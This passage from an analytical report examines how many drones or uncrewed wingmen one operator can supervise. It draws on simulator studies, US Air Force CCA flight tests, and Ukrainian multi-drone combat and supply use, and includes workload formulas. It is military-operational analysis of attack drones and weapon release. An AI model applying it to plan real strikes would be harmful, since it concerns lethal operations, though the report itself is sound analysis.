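| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

The pilots still understood the mission reasonably well once there were ten drones, but they knew much less about individual drones. With five, they could improve the plan, such as by sending a drone to finish a small building first. With 15, some mostly left the drones on autopilot and dealt with alerts. One pilot said he would be comfortable with five, that ten would be pushing it, and that he would fly 15 only in a simulator.

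Some of the fall in output per drone was unavoidable, because the buildings had only 532 inspection points and 15 drones working at the five-drone rate would have covered 594. The fall in awareness is better evidence of a limit on how many drones one person can supervise, although six people is a small group.

Xu and colleagues calculated a fan-out of 10.6 for FleetScape and treated it as an upper bound, with five to ten drones as the practical range. The upper bound is about a tenth of the number at Fort Campbell, even though both systems used a three-dimensional map. The main reason is probably how the operators gave orders. FleetScape's pilots intervened one drone at a time, and two of them asked for a way to group drones. They also had to solve each drone's problems, whereas the robots at Fort Campbell solved more of their own problems and other people dealt with the hardware.

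Mixed reality could suit soldiers better than the fully enclosed headset used at Fort Campbell because the wearer can still see the room. But the pilots sat in a quiet meeting room and had nothing to watch for. Xu and colleagues didn't study military or emergency missions. They also didn't compare the map table with an ordinary screen, so their results can't show how much the table helped.

Another approach replaces menus and maps with ordinary language. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026), the operator types one sentence, such as a request to check some houses because one might be on fire. An AI model marks the places worth checking on an old aerial map, and ordinary software divides them among the drones. A smaller AI model examines the drones' pictures, and the system sends the operator the ones that seem to show the fire.

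The researchers ran 255 simulated missions with one to five drones, which found the incident in 244 (95.7%). In five of the 11 failures, the AI model had not marked any place near the incident. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but the smaller model did not report it. In either case, an operator would get no alert and might conclude that there was no fire.

Giving the order is easy in this system, and checking the results may not be. A typical mission returned 37 pictures, and in the forest-fire missions typically only 57% of them showed the fire. If an operator spent ten seconds on each picture, 37 would take just over six minutes, slightly longer than the average flight with five drones. More drones also brought smaller and smaller savings, because every drone had to fly to the area and back. The researchers' formula for flight time with $N$ drones is

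$$T(N) \approx 332 + \frac{174}{N} \text{ seconds}$$

so even an unlimited number could not get below about five and a half minutes. Better ranking of the pictures could soon save the operator more time than a sixth drone would.

Typed orders might ease the Fort Campbell commanders' workload, which tended to rise while they were preparing a new tactic and fall once they had issued it. Describing the goal in a sentence could be quicker than choosing robots and drawing areas. But the system needed a median of 135 to 180 seconds of computing per mission, depending on the AI model. Planning takes only part of that time, because the total includes examining the pictures, but it may still be too slow for a commander who issues 14 orders in two minutes.

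Typed orders also bring a new kind of mistake. In an early version, the AI model wrote the code that sent out the drones, and one model changed the scale of the map coordinates without warning, which put every route in the wrong place. The researchers moved that step to fixed software and now show the operator the planned points before launch. They tested the system without human operators, so it is unknown whether an operator would spot such an error on the map. They plan to study planning time, workload and error detection.

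All of these systems are designed for an operator who can give the map or screen their full attention, which a fighter pilot directing drones from a cockpit can't do.

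## Fighter pilots who direct uncrewed wingmen

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), to fly alongside crewed fighters and take orders from their pilots. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), they could attack aircraft or ground targets, jam enemy systems or scout, and the Air Force expects each to cost about a third as much as a crewed fighter. Pilots would have to direct them while flying their own aircraft, which is already demanding.

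### What the pilot orders and what the software does

A fighter pilot has to fly the jet, watch its fuel, point its sensors, work out which radar contacts are hostile, and talk to the rest of the formation. Avoiding being shot down can suddenly take priority over all of these tasks. To evade a missile, the pilot may have to make a 7g turn, in which a four-kilogram arm feels like 28 kilograms and careful work on a touchscreen is impossible.

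The Air Force therefore wants pilots to give broad orders. A pilot might tell a wingman to patrol an area, and the wingman's software would choose the turns, speed and height. Each wingman has a flight control system that keeps it flying and separate mission software that turns orders into actions. The Air Force says a common standard lets it install one company's mission software on another company's aircraft (Air Force Times, *US Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration*, 2026).

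*Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (Novelly, 2026) reports that six companies are competing to supply that software. Competition may produce better software, but it also means no single number of wingmen per pilot will apply to the whole program. A pilot who can direct four wingmen with one company's software may manage only two with another's, if the second requires the pilot's help more often. A software update could also change how a wingman behaves, and the pilot would have to learn to predict it again.

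Firing is the main decision the Air Force has not left to software. In July 2026, a CCA fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target, and Air Force Materiel Command emphasised that humans kept oversight of weapon release. If oversight means approving each shot, the pilot's work will grow with the number of shots, even if the wingmen need no help flying.

Pilots will also have to fly near these jets without colliding with them. Derek Brannon, who works on the US Marine Corps' plans for its future aircraft, said that the service still had a lot to learn about flying one next to an F-35 fighter and "not hitting each other", according to The War Zone. A collision can't kill a scout drone operator who works from a ground station.

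### What the flight tests have shown

The program has two aircraft, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, which first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A, which first flew that October. Both companies won production contracts in June 2026. The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready CCAs by 2032 and 1,000 in total, and has requested $996.5 million for CCA purchases in fiscal 2027, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*.

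In early October 2026, the pilot of a single-seat F-22 in flight ordered a CCA, the YFQ-44A, to carry out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reports that the pilot acted as an airborne "quarterback", the same comparison Julie Adams used for DARPA's robot commander. However, the pilot directed only one YFQ-44A, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*.

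Earlier tests used the MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone, as a stand-in.

| Date | Who gave the orders | Aircraft directed | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | F-22 pilot | One MQ-20 | Tablet |
| February 2026 (announced) | Operator on the ground | One YFQ-42A, for over four hours | Commands sent from the ground |
| February 2026 | F-22 pilot | One MQ-20 | Autonodyne pilot interface |
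| October 2026 | F-22 pilot | One YFQ-44A | Unconfirmed |

The companies behind the October 2025 flight have described cockpit control differently. Lockheed Martin (2025), which makes the F-22, praised its "simple and intuitive interfaces". But a General Atomics vice president admitted that managing a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is really hard, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*. The General Atomics view is more convincing because the company had reason to make the job sound easy.

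In the February 2026 flight, the pilot used an interface from the software company Autonodyne to order manoeuvres and adjust waypoints. The interface may be easier to use than a tablet, but a pilot who has to correct waypoints is still doing some of the wingman's route planning. The House Armed Services Committee has asked the Air Force for a briefing on pilot interfaces for these aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service.

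In November 2026, several CCAs using Shield AI's Hivemind software flew in formation for the first time and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, credits the software with making this possible. The flight matters for pilots because wingmen that coordinate with one another need fewer orders, but it is evidence about the software, not about how many wingmen a pilot can supervise.

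An independent audit could provide some of the missing information, but GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, does not assess the CCA program individually.

### Where the numbers from one to eight come from

No public flight test has established how many uncrewed wingmen one fighter pilot can direct. Published numbers range from one to eight, but most are plans or claims.

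| Wingmen per pilot | Source of the number | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General Mark Kelly, 2023 | Advice on where to start |
| 2 | Frank Kendall's plan for 1,000 aircraft | Planning assumption |
| 2 to 5 | Air Force leaders from 2022 | Planning range |
| 6 or 7 | Mitchell Institute, 2022 | Think tank recommendation |
| 8 | Lockheed Martin's chief executive | Maker's claim |
| 3 | Simulations in Munich | Simulator result |
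| 1 | F-22 flight, October 2026 | Flight result |

Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, reached a figure of 1,000 uncrewed aircraft by assuming two for each of 500 advanced fighters, according to an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service report. This gave planners a fleet size for working out training, maintenance and organisation. The two-to-one ratio was a planning assumption, not a measurement of what pilots could do, so the Air Force's continued goal of 1,000 aircraft doesn't confirm that two is the right number.

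In a fleet with twice as many wingmen as fighters, each pilot won't necessarily direct two. Four fighters might fly with eight wingmen, with one pilot directing all eight while the other three fight. Or they might fly with only four wingmen because the rest are under repair.

The Air Force initially wanted a pilot to have as many as five drones under limited control, according to The War Zone's *New Details On The Secretive Air Force Plan For Teaming Fighter Pilots*. Kelly, who ran Air Combat Command, wanted pilots to learn with one drone before controlling two or more, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Signals intelligence* reported. The public flight tests with F-22s have followed that approach so far.

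In January 2025, Major General Joseph Kunkel, the Air Force's director of force design, said the possible ratios were "bigger than we thought". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’* reports that he based this on testing and simulations but gave no number, because the exact ratio is classified. He also said that fairly simple software had cut pilots' workload enough for them to use the drones effectively.

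Kunkel's statement deserves some weight because he had access to results that outsiders can't check. But he made it seven months before the first CCA flew, so the evidence must have come from simulations and other aircraft. "Bigger than we thought" could also mean three instead of two.

The same day, Lockheed Martin's chief executive, Jim Taiclet, claimed that it was already possible to direct as many as eight drones from an F-35. The upgraded jet, according to Taiclet, had the computing power, data storage and cloud link for the job. A pilot needs an aircraft that can send orders to eight drones in order to direct that many, but the aircraft's capability doesn't show that the pilot can choose eight good orders while under fire. Lockheed Martin also sells the F-35, so it benefits if customers see the jet as a command post.

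### What pilots have done in simulators

Axel Schulte's group at the Bundeswehr University Munich has studied this problem for more than a decade. *Single-Seat Cockpit-Based Management of Multiple UCAVs Using On-Board Cognitive Agents* (Gangl, Lettl and Schulte, 2013) describes how the pilot of a single-seat fighter could manage more than one uncrewed combat aircraft. Software on board the drones would coordinate them, so the pilot could lead them as a team.

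The group tested this kind of team command in a simulator with three uncrewed combat aircraft. Pilots completed every mission, but their workload was sometimes too low because the researchers had deliberately chosen a high degree of automation. The experiment supports the idea that one pilot can lead three wingmen when software handles most of the tasks, but it didn't test whether four would be too many.

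An underloaded pilot may have to catch up on what the wingmen are doing just as a fight starts. The Munich group therefore turned to software that adapts its help to what the pilot is doing and how busy the pilot seems.

The Universität der Bundeswehr München (2019) reports that it tested adjustable autonomy and adaptive assistance with German Air Force fighter pilots in November 2019. Two pilots took part in each of four experimental weeks, and each week began with about a day and a half of briefing. Eight pilots is a small sample, but they knew the job.

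Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte tested orders to a single drone and to a whole team, again with German Air Force pilots. A team order saves time only when all the drones should work towards the same goal. If one has to leave to jam a radar, the pilot needs a quick way to give it a separate order without redoing the plan for the others.

In another Munich experiment, participants flew a low-level attack on several targets and also had to classify pictures of targets from remote drones. They rated their workload as high. The researchers had added the picture task to raise the workload, so the ratings don't show that every mission would be so hard. However, the researchers expected the task to be typical of future missions.

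Software can also help with planning, either by proposing a plan for the pilot to approve or by pointing out mistakes in a plan the pilot makes. Later work in Munich concluded that designers should choose between these approaches case by case. Proposals are probably faster in a fight, but they risk automation bias. Criticism keeps the pilot involved but leaves them more of the planning, which they may have no time for.

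US Navy F-35 pilots have also successfully directed multiple drones in a high-quality simulator in Maryland, according to *Navy F-35 pilots train to wield drones with touchscreen tablets* (Fletcher, 2026). This makes it more plausible that one pilot can control several wingmen. But the exercise doesn't show how many drones the pilots could add before they flew worse, missed threats or approved bad shots. Pilots in a simulator also don't feel the force of a 7g turn or risk death if they look at the tablet for too long.

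### Broad orders and the busiest four minutes

The argument for giving a pilot several wingmen is that one order can keep a wingman occupied for several minutes. A pilot who tells a wingman to patrol an area may not have to speak to it again for ten minutes, whereas setting each wingman's heading would keep the pilot busy all the time. Fighter pilots already lead human wingmen by assigning tasks in this way. Giving one order to a group of wingmen could reduce the number of orders further.

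The objection is that the usual fan-out calculation leaves out the overlap between supervising the wingmen and the pilot's other work. An enemy formation that threatens the wingmen usually threatens the pilot too, so the pilot has to assign targets and give permission to fire while also manoeuvring. The radio is also busy then.

Some made-up numbers show how much depends on this. Let $a$ be the share of time the pilot's own jet takes up, $t$ the time each decision about a wingman takes, and $T$ the time between such decisions for one wingman. The pilot can then keep up with at most

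$$n = \frac{(1-a)\,T}{t}$$

wingmen. Suppose every decision takes ten seconds.

| | Own jet takes | Each wingman needs a decision every | Wingmen that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying to the area | 30% | 5 minutes | 21 |
| Fighting, with orders that last | 70% | 4 minutes | 7 |
| Fighting, with approval for each action | 70% | 40 seconds | 1 |

The pilot and the aircraft are the same in all three rows. Numbers like the Mitchell Institute's six or seven wingmen don't look absurd if a pilot's orders can stay in effect during a fight, but even two are too many if each wingman repeatedly needs approval. The important unknown is therefore how often a wingman needs a decision during combat, which no public flight test has measured.

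These estimates are also generous, because they assume the pilot can be busy all the time. Under the 70% limit from the missile research, the pilot in this example would have no time for any wingmen during the fight. Fighter pilots may tolerate a higher workload for a few minutes, but no plan should require a pilot to be busy the whole time.

Averaging a pilot's workload over a whole flight would hide the overload during a fight. If a pilot had four wingmen on a one-hour flight, with a four-minute fight in which each action needed approval, the wingmen would take only about 19% of the pilot's time over the hour. During the fight, they would take 100%, and the pilot's own jet would take another 70%.

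Supporters reasonably reply that the wingmen can be sent ahead. If they fly 50 kilometres in front and the enemy is closing on the pilot at 600 metres per second, the wingmen meet the enemy more than 80 seconds earlier. The pilot can use that time to give them targets before having to defend the fighter. Some wingmen could also serve as decoys, which need few decisions once they are in place. But long-range missiles could shorten that time, and an enemy who knows the pilot is in charge has a good reason to attack the fighter first.

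Losses increase a pilot's peak workload. Suppose two fighters each have two uncrewed wingmen and the enemy shoots one fighter down. The surviving pilot must either take over two more aircraft mid-fight or leave them with their last orders. If the plan is to take them over, the Air Force must assign each pilot fewer wingmen than the most a pilot can handle when no fighters are lost.

Management by exception would give the pilot fewer decisions to make, but a pilot dodging a missile may not have time to veto a bad shot.

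### Adding a second seat or a larger crew

The Air Force has chosen the F-22 as the first fighter to work with uncrewed wingmen. AIAA's *USAF Considering Expanding CCA Pairing Capabilities Beyond F-22* (2025) says that the service is also considering the F-16, F-35A, F-15E and F-15EX. The choice of fighter affects crew size as well as radios and software, because the F-22 and F-35A have one seat while the F-15E and F-15EX have two.

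A second crew member can direct the wingmen while the pilot flies and avoids missiles. In the example above, if that person spent 20% of the time helping with the fighter, they could handle three wingmen instead of one, with each needing approval every 40 seconds. The two jobs would no longer compete for one person's visual attention, which was the main problem for the Army's gunners.

The ratio here is still two people to three wingmen, not one to three. Two single-seat fighters would manage two wingmen in the same conditions and bring a second armed fighter. The second seat looks better if the pilot's own work is so heavy that one person can't safely direct any wingmen. The crew also needs practice, since they have to agree on who is moving what. Both people are in the same aircraft, so a hard manoeuvre can interrupt the second crew member's work as well.

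There is little flight evidence for using a separate commander, but it is encouraging. The Aviationist's *Battle Manager-Pilot Commands AI-controlled Aircraft In Real Time During Skunk Works Test* (2024) describes a test in which a "battle manager" in a cockpit used a touchscreen to command AI-controlled aircraft. The test shows that someone in the air can direct more than one such aircraft, but not how many.

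Research on helicopter crews who work with drones supports the general approach, but their missions are too different from a fighter pilot's for the numbers to apply to fighters. In *Potential of the Unmanned Wingman in Manned-Unmanned Teaming Tested in Flight*, Mehling, Viertler and Paul studied a helicopter crew working with a drone and suggested that giving the drone tasks instead of flying it may reduce the crew's workload. *Kognitive und Workload-adaptive Unterstützung von Hubschrauberpiloten in Multi-UAV Missionen* (Honecker and Schulte, 2017) describes software that adapts its help to the workload of helicopter pilots with several drones.

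The crew of a larger aircraft could divide the work further. A radar plane such as the E-3 carries more than a dozen mission specialists, none of whom have to fly, so one could direct wingmen while others watched the wider battle or handled communications. However, the aircraft is easier to find and hit than a fighter and usually has to stay further from the enemy, which makes its radio links to the wingmen longer and easier to jam. No public experiment seems to have compared the same mission run from a single-seat fighter, a two-seat fighter and a larger aircraft.

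CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* examines whether a pilot or a command centre should control the wingmen. The Air Force is at least preparing for control from the ground. In August 2026, it tested portable command posts from five vendors in Ohio, according to Air Force Materiel Command. An operator on the ground could give the wingmen full attention and hand control to a pilot only when needed.

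The best argument against relying on a remote station is that its link can be jammed. Heilemann and colleagues say that militaries can't count on a permanent link to a remote station, and that ethical guidelines call for a human decision-maker on site. Kunkel similarly said that a drone is less likely to get cut off if a person is in an aircraft next to it. A remote station gives a supervisor the most time to think, but its link may be the first to fail.

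A mixed arrangement seems more practical than either extreme. Ground operators could manage the wingmen on the way out and back, and the pilot could take a few of them into the fight. But this adds two handovers, and the pilot would receive the wingmen shortly before the busiest part of the mission. Ground operators aren't necessarily safe either, since drone operators in Ukraine work within range of the enemy.

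## One operator, several drones in Ukraine

Ukraine has a strong reason to give each operator several drones, because it is short of soldiers. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that frontline units are often at only 50% to 60% of their intended strength, and that in some sectors at most 12 fighters hold five to ten kilometres of front. Several systems now let one Ukrainian operator run a group of drones in combat. Published group sizes range from three to eight drones, and almost all of these figures come from people who make or use the systems.

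### The crew behind one drone

Even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* (The Economist, reprinted in The Straits Times in 2026). Many of Ukraine's small attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using video from the drone's camera. One pilot normally flies one FPV by hand from take-off to impact.

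Someone other than the attack pilot usually has to find the target first. In LB.ua's *How UAV pilot training has evolved over four years of war* (2026), a deputy commander of Lasar's Group, a National Guard drone unit, describes reconnaissance pilots who fly for three hours looking for signs such as tyre tracks that lead to a hidden vehicle. He compares an FPV attack to a ten-minute quad bike ride. Technicians also have to repair and arm the drones, and a field team takes them to the launch site. Michigan Public's *Inside a secret Ukrainian drone command post* (2024) describes two soldiers near Pokrovsk in December 2024 loading a truck with weapons so that a team could take one drone into the field.

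Group control mainly reduces the number of pilots needed. Five drones with crews of six need 30 people, and removing four of the five pilots still leaves 26. The reduction may be larger in practice because one field team can prepare several drones in turn, but a team can do that without new software. Yevhen Lesin of the 412th Nemesis brigade warned that automated launch from ground robots takes more people, according to *One pilot, five bombers*, Euromaidan Press' August 2026 summary of a report by the Ukrainian outlet Oboronka.

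### Four systems and their numbers

| System | Drones per operator in combat | Larger numbers | What software does | Who chooses the target | Who makes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-drone control | Not published | None published | Plans routes, prevents collisions, flies to the area | Operator chooses the destination | Ministry of Defence |
| Lasar's Group bombers | Up to 5 | None published | Plans the route and flies it | Reconnaissance crews find it, pilot lines up the strike | News report |
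| Pasika | "Small numbers" | Dozens, as an aim | Flies to the area and circles | Operator | Maker and one user |
| Swarmer | Usually 3, up to 8 | 25 tested, 100 planned | Plans the bombers' route, decides which one strikes and when | Operator, within a chosen zone | An officer and the maker |

The newest account is *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 6 November 2026). It describes a system in which the operator marks an area on a map, and the drones take off one after another and fly there without GPS. The operator can switch between drones with one click and flies each by hand only in the final minutes. The ministry doesn't say how many drones are in a group, so its statement gives no control ratio. It also doesn't name the maker, but the system may be Pasika, which closely fits the description.

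In Lasar's Group, one pilot can handle up to five heavy bombers because the pilot connects to each for only a few minutes, to line up its strike. Software plans the routes, and the bombers spend more than 25 minutes flying each way to attack targets 35 to 60 kilometres away. If a bomber flies alone for 50 minutes and needs a pilot for three, the fan-out formula would allow 17 bombers per pilot. Five bombers would keep the pilot busy for only 15 minutes of a 53-minute cycle, or 28% of the time. The unit may stop at five because of its radio links, launch crews or supply of bombers, but Euromaidan Press gives no reason for the limit.

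Sine Engineering's Pasika handles communications and navigation for FPVs and larger drones. MEXC's *New Setup Turns Ukrainian Drone Operators Into Squadron Commanders*, a repost of a November 2025 Forbes article, explains that the operator gives each drone a zone and launches the group together or in sequence. The drones circle in their zones while the operator looks through their cameras and picks targets. Separate guidance software can then steer a drone the last stretch to impact. Sine claims this makes operations three to five times more efficient but doesn't say what it measured. An operator in the National Guard's 11th Brigade, who goes by Samosud, told The Economist that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast for individual drones.

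Sine also wants one operator to run several reconnaissance drones. Its chief executive says a small drone can fly to an observation point, work for 30 to 40 minutes and come back, while the pilot only turns the camera. But the camera work is most of the job, and operators working alone in Porat's experiments got lost among four video feeds even with tools that moved the cameras for them. Software that flies the drone may therefore save less time in reconnaissance than in bombing.

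### What a Swarmer operator decides

A group running Swarmer's software usually has one scout drone and two bombers. Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* reproduces part of a 2025 Wall Street Journal report that quotes a Ukrainian officer. He says his unit has used the software more than a hundred times, typically with three drones, and that other units have used as many as eight. The figure of 25 drones comes from the company's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, and refers to tests.

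The Kyiv Independent quotes Kupriienko as saying the software had proven itself in tens of thousands of combat missions. Both this figure and the officer's figure of a hundred could be right if many units use the software, or if the company also counts missions by single drones. Kupriienko's figure doesn't show how often one person has supervised a group of drones.

According to *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025), a Swarmer group needs a crew of three (a planner, a navigator and an operator) instead of the conventional nine. With the usual three drones, that is still one person per drone. The ratio would be better with eight drones if the crew stayed at three, but none of these accounts confirms that it would.

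Accounts also differ on how much the operator decides. In the Journal's version, the operator gives the drones a zone to search and the command to engage when they spot an enemy position. The operator may look at the target before giving the order, or may give the drones permission in advance. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of the same report, supports the first reading. In it, the operator orders strikes on targets marked in the scout's video, which would be management by consent.

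Even then, one order covers several decisions. The bombers work out which of them drops what and keep attacking until the software recognises that the target has been destroyed. To limit the effect of jamming, the operator can transmit to the group only once a minute, so an order to abort could be delayed by up to a minute, even if someone else has walked into the area.

Ukrainian officials have been more cautious than the manufacturers. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the Defence AI Center, said drone swarms were "in the testing phase" (AFP, in Malay Mail, May 2026). In the same report, Swarmer's US chief executive said the company's early swarm technology had been in combat since April 2024, with human pilots stepping in once the drones reach the area. Colonel Pavlenko, Ukraine's electronic-warfare chief, told Janes that swarming software was not combat proven. But he defined swarming as a coordinated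 strike without operator involvement, which excludes drones that wait for an operator's order, so his view doesn't contradict the officer's account of three drones and a trench.

For larger groups, radio capacity may run out before the operator's attention does. Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, mainly because the networks that let drones share data are hard to scale up. At one stage, Swarmer's drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. Russian commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones over a narrow front in March 2026, but did not say how many operators took part.

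### Five drones that need two minutes each

All these systems save the operator time while the drones fly to the target. If the operator still has to fly the last part by hand, the timing of the drones' arrival matters a great deal.

Suppose five drones each need two minutes of manual control. If they arrive together, the operator takes the first at once, the second waits two minutes and the fifth waits eight. In general, if drones arrive $g$ minutes apart and each needs $m$ minutes of control, with $g$ no larger than $m$, drone number $k$ waits

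$$(k-1)(m-g)$$

minutes.

| Gap between arrivals | Waits of the five drones (minutes) | Average wait | Last drone finished after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4 | 10 minutes |
| 1 minute | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 10 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 10 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 14 minutes |

With a two-minute gap between drones, none has to wait, and the operator still finishes the fifth after ten minutes. This is probably why the ministry's drones take off one after another.

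Drones can be lost while they wait for the operator. If all five arrive together with five minutes of battery left, the operator can finish only two, since the third would need power until the sixth minute. Heavy bombers can fly longer, but they are exposed to attack while they circle. Russia is trying to produce more fibre-optic drones partly to intercept them, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank.

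If the drones are spaced exactly two minutes apart and the second takes four minutes instead of two, each of the three behind it waits two minutes. With three-minute gaps, only the third drone waits, for one minute. Without delays, three-minute gaps keep the operator busy for two minutes in every three, or 67% of the time, just below the 70% threshold from the missile research.

Gaps between arrivals also help the enemy. Pavlenko told Janes that Russia launches hundreds of long-range drones at once, but they don't reach the target area together, which gives Ukraine time to react. Five Ukrainian bombers arriving two minutes apart would give Russian troops the same advantage, with eight minutes between the first and the last. Staggering therefore suits supply flights better than attacks on an alert enemy. It also can't help much with interceptor drones, another use of Pasika, because the attacker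 decides when the targets arrive.

The alternative is to shorten the manual part. Suppose guidance software takes over once the operator has locked on to a target, and each lock takes 20 seconds. When five drones arrive at once, the last one then waits 80 seconds instead of eight minutes. This may be how Pasika helps against a massed assault, with drones already circling and an operator who only has to pick targets.

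Software for the final approach can also help a pilot who flies one drone at a time. Maksym Savanevskyi of The Fourth Law, which sells such software, says it makes a cheap radio-controlled drone two to four times more effective. Sine's chief executive estimates that a drone that can find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, against about $700 for a piloted night FPV that can lock on to a target. On hardware alone, the swarm drone would have to be as effective as roughly three or four of the cheaper ones to justify its price. Both companies are describing their own products, but Savanevskyi's approach is a real alternative to group control, because a pilot who hits more often can also do more in the same number of hours.

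### Did one battalion double its deliveries?

The 108th Separate Assault Battalion, the Da Vinci Wolves, was among the first units to use multi-drone control systematically to deliver supplies. The ministry says the technology helped the battalion double its cargo deliveries within a month.

The claimed doubling is plausible, and even modest. Suppose a supply drone flies out for 20 minutes, needs two minutes of manual control and flies back for 20. A pilot with one drone makes one delivery every 42 minutes. A second drone would double the deliveries and keep the pilot busy for only four of those 42 minutes. So two drones per pilot would be enough, without a large group, provided the ground crew could load twice as many.

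But the ministry counted deliveries, and didn't give the starting number or the number of people, drones or hours involved. A battalion that went from 20 deliveries to 40 may have received more drones or added a second pilot to the shift. It may have had better weather, or a bad month before the comparison began. Russian attacks on the roads could have forced it to use drones for supplies that trucks used to carry. The loads may also have changed. Twenty deliveries of 15 kilograms, the most a Vampire drone can carry, bring the same 300 kilograms as 40 deliveries of 7.5 kilograms.

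The battalion may also not be typical. The ministry is working to scale up the technology, so it has a reason to publicise a battalion that did well with it. Other battalions may have tried it in the same month with less success. A fairer comparison would use deliveries per operator-hour and include a similar battalion that kept flying one drone per pilot over the same weeks.

### Jamming creates work at the worst time

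Jamming drowns out radio signals with noise and can cut a drone off from its operator or from GPS. A drone that can navigate by itself may fly through a jammed area on the way to its target without an operator's help. Sine's drones, for example, work out their position from nearby radio units instead of satellites, although the company says this isn't accurate to the centimetre.

The final minutes are harder because the operator has to take over. If the link fails then, the operator has to diagnose the problem and decide whether to try again, wait or send the drone home. This could turn a two-minute job into a four-minute one and delay every drone behind it.

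Jamming can also multiply the operator's work without causing a queue. Lasar's deputy commander told LB.ua that a radio-controlled FPV may hit only on the third or fourth attempt, and that the target might drive away in the meantime. If each attempt takes two minutes of control, the operator spends six to eight minutes on a target instead of two. His unit has switched entirely to FPVs that trail a fibre-optic cable and can't be jammed. He says these hit on the first attempt, which sounds optimistic. The cable is expensive and scarce.

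Staggering the drones' arrivals also helps when a jammer covers the target area, because the operator learns about it from the first drone and can redirect the other four. If all five arrive together, the operator may lose contact with them all before understanding why. Mapping software from Farsight Vision shows pilots where enemy jamming and radio dead zones are likely to be. This should prevent some emergencies, but the map can't show a jammer that the enemy has only just switched on.

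Ground robots need their operators even more. The manufacturer DevDroid lets its robots cross only short stretches without a link before the operator takes over again, because frontline roads are cratered and unmarked. These robots can go unattended for much less time than a bomber on a 25-minute flight, so Lasar's five-to-one ratio is a poor guide to how many of them one person could drive.

These capacities also don't last. In *Teaching the humans in the loop*, a paper on Ukrainian drone training, Matlack and Gill (2026) expect an unmanned system produced today to be vulnerable to new jamming and other countermeasures within six months. A group of drones that one operator could manage in spring may need much more help by autumn, even if the software hasn't changed.

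### Operators as targets

Each side has good reason to attack the other's drone crews, since killing a trained pilot does more damage than shooting down a cheap drone. Robert Brovdi made Russian crews priority targets after taking command of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just declared open season on Russia's drone nests*. LB.ua reports that Ukrainian units also earn points for destroying Russian crews under a national reward scheme.

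Russian attacks on Ukrainian crews are harder to quantify. In August 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* described Russian drones striking targets just behind the front, where many drone crews work. The institute has since reported growing attacks on supply routes and positions there, including by large drones that carry smaller ones. Russian developers have reportedly also built relay drones that extend other drones' range to as much as 60 kilometres. These reports don't show how many of the victims were drone operators, but they do mean that a crew some distance from the trenches still has to hide, move and listen for drones.

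Taking cover causes more delay when one person supervises several drones. Suppose the operator in the earlier example takes cover for three minutes just as the second of five drones arrives, with the drones arriving two minutes apart. Drones 2 to 5 then each wait three minutes, for a total of 12 minutes, compared with three minutes for a pilot with one drone. If the operator is killed, all five drones lose their supervisor.

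However, using fewer operators puts fewer people in danger. Five bombers that arrive two minutes apart keep one pilot at work for about an hour, only eight minutes longer than a single bomber would. Five pilots with one bomber each would be exposed for a combined total of more than four hours.

Moving the pilot away from the front is probably the better solution. Lasar's Group flew its first aircraft remotely in May 2022, and its deputy commander expects the entire war to be fought remotely soon. Verkkouutiset's *Salamyhkäinen drooniyksikkö aiheutti rintamalla massiiviset tappiot*, a Finnish summary of another Wall Street Journal report, describes dozens of the unit's pilots working around the clock in a secret bunker. Pilots there can watch their screens without also having to watch the sky, but people still have to load and launch the bombers within range of Russian drones.

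### What operators say about fatigue and mistakes

Very few Ukrainian operators have publicly described what it is like to run several drones, and most of those who have are satisfied users. Sine says its operators find the work simpler, safer and faster, but that it can't publish their comments for security reasons. There seem to be no public figures on how often an operator running a group of drones picks the wrong target, forgets a drone or has to stop because of exhaustion.

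Fatigue should matter, because a three-hour reconnaissance flight lasts much longer than most experiments did. Lasar's deputy commander calls the work "very hard" and says instructors spend two months on combat missions for every month of teaching. But these conditions apply to crews in general, so they don't show whether five drones are more tiring than one.

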